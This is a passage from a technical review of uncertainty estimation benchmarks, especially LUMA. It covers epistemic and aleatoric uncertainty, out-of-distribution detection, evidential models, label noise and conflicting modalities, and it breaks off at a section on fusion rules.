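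In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured epistemic error directly. They trained a separate image generator for each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals), using normalizing flows, a type of network that gives the exact probability density of any picture. Bayes' rule gives the exact p(y|x) for each generated picture, and a classifier's epistemic error is its log loss minus the entropy of p(y|x). For ResNet-18, a standard image network, this error fell from 0.160 nats with 100 training pictures to 0.026 with 40,000. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117, after rising to 0.141 with 1,000 pictures.

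A designer who withholds data can't assume that epistemic uncertainty will rise by a fixed amount, or that it will rise at all for every network. Training on 400 times as many pictures cut ResNet-18's error by 84 per cent, but the curve that Khorasani and colleagues fitted to the larger ResNet-50 implies that the same increase would cut its error by only about 20 per cent.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty usually fall as training data increases, though this depends on the method. Valdenegro-Toro found that ensembles of five networks became clearly more certain with more data. With Monte Carlo dropout, uncertainty also fell on a toy classification task but barely changed on a toy regression task. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026), networks trained on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data estimated how old people looked. The aleatoric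 variance stayed near 18 years squared, a standard deviation of about 4.2 years, while the epistemic estimate was lower with all the data than with smaller fractions. By contrast, *JUCAL* found that the aleatoric estimate rose on average with more training data, although the true value should not.

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data grows, and evidential models are the most worrying exception. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several methods on binary classification and found that more training data increased the average test uncertainty of evidential learning, but lowered it or left it unchanged for every other method.

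Even a deep ensemble responds to missing data only indirectly. Its members share one training set, so withholding data changes their disagreement only if it lets different random starts lead to more varied predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the disagreement caused by randomness in training with the disagreement caused by drawing a different training set. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement from changing the training set was on average only 11 per cent of the disagreement from training randomness.

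Short training can also mimic the effect of limited data. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) trained classifiers on nested sets of 138 to 137,593 radiographs. Each run made 150 passes through its training set in batches of 48, or about 450 weight updates for the smallest set and 430,000 for the largest. After 450 updates, a network may still give every answer a similar probability. If all members of an ensemble do this, the decomposition wrongly counts their uncertainty as aleatoric.

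Giving every set 430,000 updates would create the opposite problem, because the network trained on the smallest set would process each radiograph about 150,000 times and probably memorize it. A fairer rule is to end each run when its loss on a fixed validation set stops improving, and to measure the waiting period before stopping in updates instead of passes through the training data. LUMA's baselines use early stopping, which makes runs comparable only if the validation data stay the same when the training data change.

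### A region with no data

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty caused by a finite sample from epistemic uncertainty caused by applying a model where its training data are uninformative. A large training set can still have gaps. In an experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a Bayesian model became worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew, because the spread of plausible weights shrank.

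In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) vary the coverage of the training data while keeping the number of rows fixed. Their task is to predict a value, not a class, from tables of numbers. They sort the rows by distance from the average row and divide them into five equal shells. In the balanced condition, each shell supplies 20 per cent of the training rows. In the other condition, the four inner shells supply 25 per cent each and the outermost supplies none. Both conditions use the same pool of evaluation rows. Because the researchers generate the target values from a known process, they can also calculate the epistemic uncertainty that a method should report for each row.

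In this design, a method's epistemic uncertainty estimates could change correctly in every shell while their average falls. Removing the outermost shell gives each inner shell a quarter more data. If all five shells start with the same epistemic uncertainty, and it is inversely proportional to the number of training rows, it falls by 20 per cent in each inner shell. The overall average then rises only if the outermost shell's uncertainty rises by more than 80 per cent. Benchmark designers therefore need to report estimates separately for test inputs inside and outside the gap.

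Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods. The rank correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true value ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the ranking of methods was fairly stable whether or not the outermost shell had training data. An evidential network was one of the two worst methods. But evidential estimates do not always fail when coverage changes. *SEVI* (2026), an evidential method for safer reinforcement learning, trained models with 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the training data from one region and tested each model on the same 50 recorded runs through that region. The epistemic estimate was highest with 10 per cent and lowest with 100 per cent.

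A randomly chosen test set can completely miss a gap in the training data. *SteelAgent* (2026) used 1,636 synthetic observations in twelve groups. When it held out individual observations at random, the model's prediction intervals contained the true value 90.6 per cent of the time. When it held out two whole groups, the figure dropped to 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, a benchmark that removes one subgroup once could easily give an unrepresentative result.

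In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) compared missing data with bad labels. They merged the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST into two broad ones, such as tops and bottoms. In one run, they left bags out of training and gave trousers random labels. Unlike images from a wholly missing class, the bags still had a correct answer, because they belonged to one of the two broad classes.

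They then made two estimates of how much a single network's predictions would vary with different training data. One assumes equal label noise everywhere, and the other uses the network's errors on individual training samples, so it also responds to local noise. The ratio of the two identified the noisy subgroup with an AUROC of 0.99. Neither estimate identified the missing subgroup with an AUROC above 0.69, and results varied widely over five runs. On handwritten digits, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.97 for the noisy subgroup and at most 0.80 for the missing one. Missing data was much harder to recognize than noisy labels, even in a fairly simple task.

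### LUMA's diversity control

LUMA's software changes diversity by favouring samples close to the centre of their class. Using features from a pretrained network, as its label-noise rule does, it measures each sample's distance d from the class centre and draws the sample with a probability proportional to

1/dᵏ

The user sets k. For three samples at distances 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities on the first draw are:

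| Setting | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| k = 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| k = 2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

For the low-diversity version, Bezirganyan and colleagues set k to 20. A sample 1.2 times as far from the centre as another is then about 38 times (1.2²⁰) less likely to be drawn.

The effect of this weighting depends on the features. In a space with many dimensions, most samples can lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, so the weights have little effect on the spread. Suppose a class has a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in D independent directions, and the pool is very large. The weighting then reduces the average squared distance from the centre by a fraction k/D (for k below D). At k = 20, the reduction is 80 per cent with 25 directions but only 4 per cent with 500. The same k can therefore reduce the spread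 of images, recordings and texts by very different amounts, so a benchmark should report the reduction achieved for each modality.

LUMA draws 600 images per class, and CIFAR-100 has only 600, so without extra images the software would select all of them whatever the value of k. LUMA's pool also includes synthetic images, which gives the software a choice. In the study by Khorasani and colleagues, generated animal images had only 75 to 92 per cent of the feature variance of real ones. If LUMA's synthetic images are also more typical than real photographs, a high k will both reduce the dataset's diversity and increase its share of synthetic images.

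Which examples count as typical depends on the pretrained network that supplies the features. Distances between images may reflect backgrounds more than animals, and distances between recordings may reflect the speaker's voice more than the pronunciation of the word. A class can also form two clusters, such as foxes photographed by day and by night. Its centre then lies between them, so the weighting favours the few photographs taken at dusk and treats the ordinary day and night ones as unusual. Repeating the experiment with features from another network would show whether the result depends on the network. Where speakers are identified in the source recordings, a designer could avoid relying on such features by comparing 500 recordings from five speakers with 500 from a hundred.

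### Less diversity and higher accuracy

In LUMA, most of the dropout and ensemble estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell when the training data was less diverse, although one would expect them to rise. Image accuracy, which one would expect to fall, rose by 0.058 for dropout and 0.066 for the ensemble, or about 240 and 280 more correct answers in 4,200. These increases are too large to attribute to the chance selection of test images. RCML's epistemic estimate did rise, by 16.16 per cent.

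Dropout and ensembles may have failed to detect unfamiliar inputs, because networks can make confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. But this doesn't explain the accuracy, since a classifier trained mostly on daylight photographs of foxes seen from the side should do worse on a full range of fox photographs, however confident it is.

The narrower classes may also have been easier to separate. Photographs near the centre of one class tend to be less similar to those of other classes, so a network could learn a clearer boundary from them. The image networks were weak even on clean data, and unusual photographs may have hindered their training more than helped it. Leaving those photographs out could then improve accuracy even on a full-range test set, and lower uncertainty would be partly justified.

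The most likely explanation is that the test set also became less diverse. Bezirganyan and colleagues describe using the diversity weights to draw 600 samples per class, then splitting them into 500 for training and 100 for testing. Read literally, this makes both sets less diverse, though they do not explicitly say that the test samples changed. The test set would then lack the unusual photographs that should have caused uncertainty, and the 500 training samples per class would cover the remaining range more densely. Accuracy should then rise and epistemic uncertainty should fall, as most of the results show.

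Testing the networks on a fixed, full-range test set would distinguish these explanations. The designer would have to set the test samples aside before drawing any training data, and report the estimates by distance from the class centre. Compared with networks trained on diverse data, networks trained on the narrower set should give these results:

| Explanation | Accuracy on the full-range test set | Epistemic estimate for distant inputs |
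|---|---|---|
| The methods miss unfamiliar inputs | Falls | Stays level or falls |
| Narrower classes are easier to learn | Rises | Falls |
| LUMA's test set was narrower too | Falls | Rises |

More than one explanation may be true. Using a narrow test set for the networks trained on diverse data would show how much of the accuracy gain comes from easier test samples.

Until someone runs these controls, RCML's increase is not evidence that it detected the loss of diversity. If the test set was narrower, RCML's epistemic estimate probably should not have risen. The rise may have the same cause as under label noise and sample noise, a loss of evidence, since a 16.16 per cent increase corresponds to a drop in evidence from about 56 to 42 units.

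### Active learning as an indirect test

A good epistemic estimate should help identify which samples are worth labelling. In active learning based on such estimates, a model trains on a small labelled set and scores a pool of unlabelled samples by epistemic uncertainty. Annotators label the samples with the highest scores, and the model trains again on the larger set. Researchers can compare its accuracy with that of a model whose new samples were chosen at random or by total entropy.

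Khorasani and colleagues ran this comparison on generated images of ImageNet classes. With the same labelling budget, choosing samples by exact epistemic uncertainty increased accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by total entropy. It also reached the same intermediate accuracy with 47.8 per cent fewer labels. But they calculated this uncertainty from the true p(y|x), which no practical method has access to. The result shows how useful a perfect estimate could be, but doesn't show whether an ensemble or dropout gets close to one.

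Nodet and George tested practical estimates in a similar way. They added the missing subgroup to the training data, continued training, and checked which wrong predictions became correct. Their two variance estimates predicted these corrections with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST and about 0.8 on handwritten digits. This tests the estimates more directly than a full active learning experiment, because it checks individual predictions instead of overall accuracy.

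A poor active learning result does not prove that an epistemic estimate is wrong. Wizgall and colleagues cite work showing that the best samples to label are not generally those with the highest epistemic scores. Suppose one kind of photograph has 0.6 nats of epistemic uncertainty and makes up one in a thousand test inputs, while another has 0.2 nats and makes up one in ten. If a single label removed all the uncertainty about its kind, labelling the rarer one would lower the average by 0.0006 nats and labelling the more common one by 0.02. Choosing the highest score would select the rarer kind even if the estimates were accurate, although labelling the more common one would lower the average about 33 times as much. The highest-scoring samples may also be near-duplicates, in which case labelling all of them would be mostly redundant.

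A good result can also be misleading, because if the pool contains very little aleatoric uncertainty, total entropy is nearly all epistemic, and a method that can't separate the two will still choose well. A designer can make the test harder by adding the previous section's randomly labelled grey rectangles to the pool and including enough of them in the first training set for the model to recognize them. A method that selects by total entropy would keep choosing the rectangles, whereas one that uses a good epistemic estimate would soon stop.

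## Held-out classes and out-of-distribution inputs

The most drastic way to withhold training data is to leave out whole classes. If the nature reserve trains its classifier without fox cubs, a photograph of a cub still has a correct label, because a cub is a fox. If it trains the classifier without any foxes, the only possible answers are deer, badger and lynx, which are all wrong for a photograph of a fox. The classifier should therefore reject the photograph, as with the drone.

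### A third kind of uncertainty or an extreme case

Uncertainty about a held-out class, such as foxes, can be treated as epistemic because the model has learned nothing about foxes, and training on labelled photographs of them would fix that. Valdenegro-Toro accordingly expects epistemic uncertainty to be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it, and recommends it as the first choice for detecting OOD inputs.

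*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues the opposite, that epistemic uncertainty concerns which known label is right, while OOD detection concerns whether the input came from the training distribution. If the model were trained on unlimited photographs of deer, badgers and lynxes, its epistemic uncertainty should fall to zero, but the camera would still photograph foxes, which are OOD. If epistemic uncertainty measured whether inputs were OOD, a value of zero would mean that no OOD inputs existed.

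This argument assumes that unlimited data would determine the model's predictions for every input, including foxes. That is true of a model with few weights, such as the single layer on fixed features in the paper's own experiment, because the plausible weights converge. A deep network has many more weights than the data can determine, so the members of an ensemble could make the same predictions for every deer but different ones for foxes, though nothing in the data forces their predictions to differ.

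The two sides also mean different things by "more data". A classifier with no fox class can learn to recognize foxes only if it gets photographs of foxes and a new label, not just more photographs of the classes it already knows. OOD uncertainty is therefore epistemic only if the extra data can include new classes.

Ambiguous inputs from known classes also have high total uncertainty, so switching to that score does not avoid the dispute. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes. When the same paper compared these photographs with images of new classes, scores based on the model's outputs separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

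### A jackal and a drawing of a fox

The views differ on two hard cases. In the first, suppose a jackal walks past the reserve's original four-class camera. Every member of the ensemble gives "fox" a probability of 0.97 and divides the rest equally among the other three classes. The total entropy is 0.168 nats, out of a possible 1.386, and the disagreement is zero. The members all give "fox" a high probability because the features that distinguish a fox from a deer, a badger or a lynx also fit a jackal.

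Epistemic uncertainty is zero here if it means disagreement among plausible models, but high if it means uncertainty that more training data would reduce, because a few labelled examples of jackals would change the answer. A test with held-out classes uses the second meaning, so it can count an ensemble as wrong even when the ensemble has correctly computed the disagreement among its members.

Such confident mistakes also occur in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested a network on pictures of dogs after training it on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Scoring each picture by its distance from the nearest class in the network's feature space gave an AUROC of 0.537. The network had not learned the features that tell a dog from a cat, because separating its training classes did not require them.

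The second case is a pencil drawing of a fox, given to a classifier trained only on photographs. The drawing is unfamiliar, but "fox" is still the correct answer, and training on drawings would help the classifier reach it. A classifier that already recognizes the fox is right to be confident. If a benchmark counts all drawings as OOD inputs that should get high uncertainty, it penalizes this classifier for generalizing well.

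The cases involve different types of shift. In a new-class shift, usually called semantic shift, no available label is correct. In a changed-input shift, or covariate shift, the inputs look or sound different but the correct label is still available. The corruptions that some researchers use as OOD data are covariate shifts. The type can depend on the list of classes. For example, an unfamiliar breed of dog is a changed input for a classifier with the class "dog", but a new class for one that names breeds.

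The two types of shift need separate tests because uncertainty should be high for every OOD input under new-class shift, but should rise only as far as the model's accuracy falls under changed-input shift. Training for one can also worsen performance on the other. In the same paper, outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on changed inputs by more than 10 per cent.

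### Near and far

Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near and far. Valdenegro-Toro does this by distance from the training data in feature space, and describes near inputs as hard to detect and far ones as very easy. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of video clips, instead takes near-OOD samples from held-out classes of the same dataset and far-OOD samples from other datasets.

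The two definitions can conflict. A drone in front of the reserve's own camera looks like none of the known animals, so it is far by the first definition and near by the second. A photo of a jackal from a zoo's website is probably near by the first and far by the second. A benchmark should therefore state both where an OOD sample came from and how closely it resembles a known class.

Samples from another dataset are often too easy to detect because they differ in more than their class. They may also have different colours, sharpness, background noise or compression. For example, a detector that has only learned to recognize the reserve's camera gets an AUROC of 1 if all the known animals come from that camera and all the jackals, the held-out class, come from another. If the test also includes known animals, such as foxes and deer, from the second camera, the detector cannot tell them from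 the jackals, and its AUROC on that camera's photographs is 0.5.

Datasets can also share classes. Dong and colleagues removed 31 of the 101 action classes in the UCF101 dataset before using it as OOD data for the HMDB51 dataset, because those classes overlapped with classes in HMDB51. If they had stayed in, a model would have scored lower for correctly recognizing familiar actions.

### LUMA's eight held-out classes

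Bezirganyan and colleagues avoid the problem of different sources by holding out eight of LUMA's own 50 classes, with 3,859 samples in total. They held out the classes that had too few recordings to provide 600 samples after matching the modalities, and did not select for similarity to known classes. The test's difficulty therefore depends on which words people happened to say in audiobooks, Wikipedia readings and volunteer recordings. A class that closely resembles one of the 42 known classes should be much harder to detect than one that doesn't, and a single average AUROC hides the difference. A designer could report results for each class separately, along with its distance from the nearest known class.

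The shortage may also have made the held-out recordings differ in quality from the known ones. When the speech recognizer rejected a recording, people checked it only if its class had no more than 800 samples. That rule covered all eight held-out classes but probably a minority of the known ones, since about 70 per cent of the known classes have more than 900 recordings. The held-out classes may therefore have a larger share of words that are hard to make out, and a detector could flag a word because it is mumbled.

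These are the AUROCs for separating known from held-out classes by each model's epistemic estimate:

| Method | Image | Audio | Text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| RCML (evidential) | – | – | – | 0.91 |

If the known samples are the 4,200 in the test set, sampling error around 0.5 is only about ±0.013, so the image scores are slightly better than guessing but of no practical use. The fused scores are harder to explain, because the fused ensemble classifies nearly all the known samples correctly, yet its epistemic estimate is no higher for held-out classes.

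The comparison changes both the method and the score. RCML's score is K/S, while dropout and the ensemble use the Gaussian-logits entropy, which does not measure disagreement. The ensemble's members may therefore have disagreed about the held-out classes without the score reflecting it. Computing the mutual information, the total entropy and the highest class probability for all three methods would settle the question without new training.

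For RCML, the choice of score probably matters less. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, show that when total evidence is large, the mutual information of an evidential model is approximately

(K − 1) / (2S)

For a fixed number of classes, this ranks inputs in the same order as K/S, so the AUROC would be nearly the same.

An AUROC of 0.91 also leaves many errors. Suppose the scores for known and held-out samples follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. A threshold that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of known samples would then reject about 60 per cent of held-out ones. If one input in a hundred were OOD, only about 11 per cent of the rejected inputs would be OOD.

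### Whether RCML measures epistemic uncertainty

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), a critique of evidential models, notes that many authors call them state of the art at OOD detection. But a model can detect OOD inputs well without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that a widely used family of evidential training objectives has a fixed target. For each input x, the best possible network outputs

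αₖ = 1 + ν p(k|x)

where p(k|x) is the true probability of class k. The number ν is 1/λ, and λ is a setting that the engineer chooses to limit the evidence. The α values then add up to K + ν, so the reported uncertainty is K/(K + ν). The number of training samples does not appear in this formula.

With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the uncertainty is 10/110, or 0.09. With λ = 0.1, it is 10/20, or 0.5. Neither figure falls as the training set grows, although epistemic uncertainty should. The aleatoric estimate also depends on λ. For a photograph with only one possible label, the average entropy should be zero, but the target gives 0.43 nats when λ = 0.01 and 1.49 nats when λ = 0.1. In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the epistemic estimates of several evidential methods stayed almost constant as the training set grew and accuracy improved.

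Shen and colleagues explain how an evidential model can still detect OOD inputs. Training raises total evidence for familiar inputs, and evidence often stays lower for unfamiliar ones. Energy-based OOD detectors work in almost the same way, summing the exponentials of a classifier's logits and treating a low sum as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential models are better understood as OOD detectors of this kind.

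RCML was not among the methods tested, so the proof may not apply to it exactly. Still, RCML's results on LUMA fit the description. It separated held-out classes well, but its epistemic estimate also roughly doubled under label noise.

Researchers replying in 2026 concede much of the criticism. Liu and colleagues accept that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data, but argue that it has a sound Bayesian meaning as "distributional" uncertainty, the spread of plausible class probabilities for one input. They reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights, which an evidential model leaves out because it uses a single set of weights. Their argument supports using evidential uncertainty as a measure of distributional uncertainty, but not as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is how LUMA uses it.

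*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies evidential learning to search-engine clicks. It accepts that training does not in theory converge on the right distribution, but treats the method as a useful heuristic. Penalizing overconfident distributions and stopping training early together keep the model from collapsing onto a single answer.

As a different remedy, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to imitate the spread of their predictions. This improved OOD detection, most clearly on CIFAR-100, and gave an epistemic estimate that behaved as it should, but training the extra networks takes more compute.

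Researchers could test RCML directly on LUMA by training it on 50, 100, 200 and 500 samples per class and measuring K/S on fixed sets of samples from known and held-out classes. If K/S is a good epistemic estimate, it should fall steadily for the known classes and stay higher for the held-out ones. If it stays level for the known classes while accuracy improves, K/S is detecting unfamiliar inputs without measuring the uncertainty that more training data would reduce.

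### When only some modalities are new

In LUMA's OOD samples, the photograph, the word and the text all belong to a held-out class. Multimodal inputs can be new in other ways:

| What is new | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Every modality | A jackal's photograph, call and description | High uncertainty in each modality and in the fused output |
| One modality | A fox seen by a new thermal camera, with a familiar call and description | High uncertainty for the image; the fused answer may still be confident |
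| Only the pairing | A clear photograph of a fox with a badger's call | Low uncertainty in each modality, and a warning that they do not match |

*General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework* (2023) tests similar cases: familiar images with the wrong text, matching pairs from a new environment, and noisy inputs such as blurred images from a faulty sensor. A mismatched pair is also a form of conflict, so benchmark designers have to decide whether to count it as OOD, conflict or both.

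The fused estimate alone cannot identify the case in the middle row. Suppose the image, audio and text each give logits of (6, 0) for fox and badger. Averaging them gives "fox" a probability of 0.998. If a thermal image replaces the original image and gives (0, 0), the average is (4, 0) and the probability is still 0.982. That confidence is reasonable if the audio and text are reliable, but an engineer who needs to know that the camera has changed would have to check the estimate from the image alone.

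MultiOOD covers only the first row, but it uses real recordings. It has more than 85,000 clips from five datasets of human actions, with video, audio and optical flow (the motion of each part of the picture between frames). The table gives Dong and colleagues' near-OOD results for video and optical flow, before any special training. One detector uses the highest class probability, and the other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest known class.

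| Dataset | Known / held-out classes | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 50 / 51 | 99.2% | 0.957 | 0.971 |
| HMDB51 | 25 / 26 | 89.3% | 0.877 | 0.853 |
| Kinetics-600 | 129 / 100 | 80.1% | 0.762 | 0.358 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 4 / 4 | 71.5% | 0.676 | 0.430 |

The distance score is the better of the two scores on UCF101 but worse than guessing on the last two datasets, so a result on one dataset is weak evidence of how a score will perform on another. The AUROC of the highest probability falls as accuracy falls.

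Dong and colleagues also found that modalities disagree more about held-out classes. They measured this by adding up the absolute differences between the class probabilities from video and from optical flow, which gives a total from 0 to 2. On HMDB51, the average was 0.63 for known actions and 1.42 for held-out ones. Their training method, Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), increases this gap by making the modalities agree on the correct class and differ on all the others. When inputs are scored by their highest class probability, A2D raises the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.710 on EPIC-Kitchens, but only from 0.762 to 0.765 on Kinetics-600.

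According to *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026), all earlier work on multimodal OOD detection relied on A2D and used single-modality detectors at test time. The paper's own detector predicts the fused class probabilities from those of the separate modalities and treats a large error as a sign of an OOD input. Both approaches use the relation between modalities as evidence of novelty. But a faulty soundtrack on a known action can disturb the same relation, so a high score could come from either a novel input or a faulty soundtrack.

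### Classes the encoder has already seen

A model may have encountered a class even if that class was held out of its training set. Many classifiers start from an encoder, a network that turns inputs into features, which someone else has already trained on a much larger collection. If that collection included a held-out class such as jackals, the class is contaminated, and the encoder may represent jackals well even though the classifier has no label for them.

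LUMA's eight held-out classes are probably not new to its text baseline, which classifies features from BERT. BERT's pretraining text almost certainly mentioned everyday objects and animals like those in the held-out classes. The classes are new to the image and audio baselines, which are plain networks trained on LUMA. The text baseline's AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54 show no benefit from BERT's pretraining, though low scores don't rule one out.

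Contamination can make detection easier, because the encoder may already have features that separate the new class from the known ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that larger models with more pretraining were generally better at detecting OOD inputs. But even with features from a very large image encoder pretrained on internet-scale data, no detector could get the error down to 5 per cent, because some known and new images had features that were too similar.

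An average AUROC can hide the effect of classes the encoder has already seen. Suppose a benchmark has eight held-out classes of equal size, six of which the encoder has seen. If the AUROC is 0.95 for those six and 0.60 for the other two, the average is 0.86, which greatly overstates how well the model would detect something new. A designer can check for this by training a second encoder from scratch without the held-out classes, which is practical for small images and single words. For a large encoder, the alternative is to search its training data for the held-out classes and report results separately for any that appear there.

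### Label noise and new classes

Label noise also makes new classes harder to detect. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 OOD detectors on 396 image classifiers trained with clean or noisy labels. When 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5 per cent.

Much of the fall comes from known inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The overall AUROC is a weighted average:

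AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correctly classified inputs + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC for misclassified inputs

Both AUROCs on the right compare known inputs with OOD inputs. For detectors that use the highest class probability, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a median AUROC of about 0.5 for misclassified inputs, however accurate the classifier was. If the AUROC for correctly classified inputs is 0.95, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy has an overall AUROC of 0.93 and one with 60 per cent accuracy has 0.77, even though the detector separates each group from OOD inputs equally well in both cases. The same effect may explain the pattern in the MultiOOD table.

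This could explain part of the weak result for LUMA's images, where the ensemble's accuracy is only 0.387. But with the same two figures, the AUROC would still be 0.67 instead of 0.54. The same explanation cannot account for the fused result, because the fused ensemble makes almost no mistakes on known classes.

OOD detection depends on the type of label noise as well as the amount. At the same noise rate, accuracy was similar across noise types, but uniform noise harmed OOD detection most and real annotators' mistakes harmed it least. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when mistakes are spread evenly, a network cannot learn which images warrant lower confidence, so its confidence falls for all of them. The detectors that performed best under label noise measured distances between features instead of using class probabilities. Even with a network pretrained on ImageNet, all 20 detectors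 confused misclassified images of known classes with images of new classes when bird species and aircraft models were held out.

Methods for training on noisy labels can recover much of the accuracy lost to label noise, but not necessarily the ability to detect new classes. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, six reached similar accuracies, between 74.6 and 79.3 per cent, but their near-OOD AUROCs ranged from 0.478 to 0.774. The most accurate method had a far-OOD AUROC of only 0.639, while another reached 0.761.

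Mao and colleagues call the underlying problem uncertainty collapse. Known images that the model misclassifies with low confidence get the same scores as OOD images, and their features also overlap. To check that the misclassified images were not simply hard, they compared training on clean and noisy labels. For one method, noisy labels lowered the AUROC between misclassified known images and OOD images from about 0.71 to 0.50, even though the model made fewer mistakes.

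Far-OOD inputs can also be harder to detect than near-OOD ones. One method in the CIFAR-100 test had an AUROC of 0.768 for near-OOD images and only 0.604 for far-OOD images. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. In tests with real label noise, the most accurate method was also the best at detecting OOD images on a set of food photographs, but not on a set of animal photographs.

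For some purposes this confusion does no harm, since the reserve may want a person to look at both a misclassified fox and a jackal. It matters when the reserve has to decide what to fix, because it would clean the labels for the fox but add a new class for the jackal. A benchmark can test for this confusion by combining the two manipulations. It trains each model with and without label noise, then compares the held-out samples separately with the known samples the model classifies correctly and with those it misclassifies.

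## Conflicting and missing modalities

A multimodal classifier can be uncertain even when every input is clear. If the reserve's camera takes a sharp photograph of a fox while its microphone makes a clean recording of a badger, a network for either modality would be confident, but the two would predict different animals. Bezirganyan and colleagues define conflict as this kind of confident disagreement. A muffled recording would not conflict with the same photograph, because the recording would not favour any animal.

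*Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (Duan, Sun et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes noisy inputs from misaligned ones. A noisy input usually has high uncertainty, but a misaligned input clearly shows the wrong thing, so its uncertainty is low and it can be detected only by comparing it with the other inputs.

To measure conflict, Bezirganyan and colleagues use a formula from subjective logic, the theory behind evidential models. For two modalities with class probabilities p and q, and uncertainties u₁ and u₂ (each K/S), it is

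degree of conflict = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_K − q_K|) × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

The sum measures how far apart the probabilities are, and the last two factors shrink the result if either modality has little evidence. Suppose the photograph gives 38 units of evidence for a fox and none for a badger, so its uncertainty is 0.05. Three recordings would then give these results:

| Recording | Evidence for fox, badger | Uncertainty | Degree of conflict |
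|---|---|---|---|
| A clear badger | 0, 38 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Silence | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A call that both animals make equally often | 19, 19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The shared call does not contradict the photograph, yet this measure assigns it half as much conflict as the clear badger. This happens because K/S does not depend on how the evidence is divided, so a well-understood ambiguity counts as confidence.

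### Which kind of uncertainty conflict is

The correct uncertainty depends on why the modalities disagree. If a fault in the reserve's records sometimes attaches a recording from the wrong visit, including in the training data, mismatched pairs are part of the training distribution. Any remaining uncertainty about their labels is then aleatoric, and it may be zero. If annotators labelled every sample from the photograph alone, a well-trained model should rely on the photograph and make a confident prediction. If the labels followed the photograph and the recording equally often, the label entropy for a conflicting pair would be 0.693 nats.

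If all the training pairs matched, a mismatched pair is an OOD input, even though each half resembles the training data. If the recording is really of a fox, but the audio network was trained on too few fox recordings to recognize it, the uncertainty is epistemic, and training on more of them would remove it.

The two networks' outputs could be identical in all these cases, so a benchmark has to record how it created each conflict and whether the training set contains similar ones. Duan and colleagues put conflict in both the training and test sets, in up to 60 per cent of samples. At 60 per cent, accuracy on the HandWritten digits fell by 6.8 per cent with their method and by 10 to 16 per cent with five others. These figures don't separate the effect of worse training from that of harder test samples. A benchmark could measure each effect by training one model on matched pairs and another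 on mismatched pairs, then testing both models on each kind.

### Redundant and complementary information

Modalities can also differ without conflicting. Information from one modality is redundant if it repeats what another provides, and complementary if it rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. Suppose a photograph narrows an animal to a fox or a badger, with equal probability, and a recording narrows it to a fox or a lynx, also with equal probability. If both correctly exclude every other class, the animal must be a fox.

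| Relation between modalities | What fused uncertainty should do |
|---|---|
| Redundant: a copy of the same recording | Stay the same |
| Independent witnesses that agree | Fall |
| Complementary | Fall, possibly to zero |
| Conflicting | Rise, unless the training data show which modality to trust |

In the fox example, the entropy should fall from 0.693 nats to zero. Averaging the two sets of probabilities instead raises it to 1.04, because the average is 0.5 for a fox and 0.25 each for a badger and a lynx. With plenty of evidence, the degree of conflict is about 0.5, even though the two modalities together identify the animal. A benchmark therefore needs complementary pairs as well as matched and conflicting ones, since without them it would reward a method that becomes uncertain whenever modalities differ.

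### What fusion rules do with disagreement

Evidential models convert evidence into beliefs by dividing the evidence for each class by S. The beliefs and the uncertainty then sum to one. Four common ways to fuse two such sets are:

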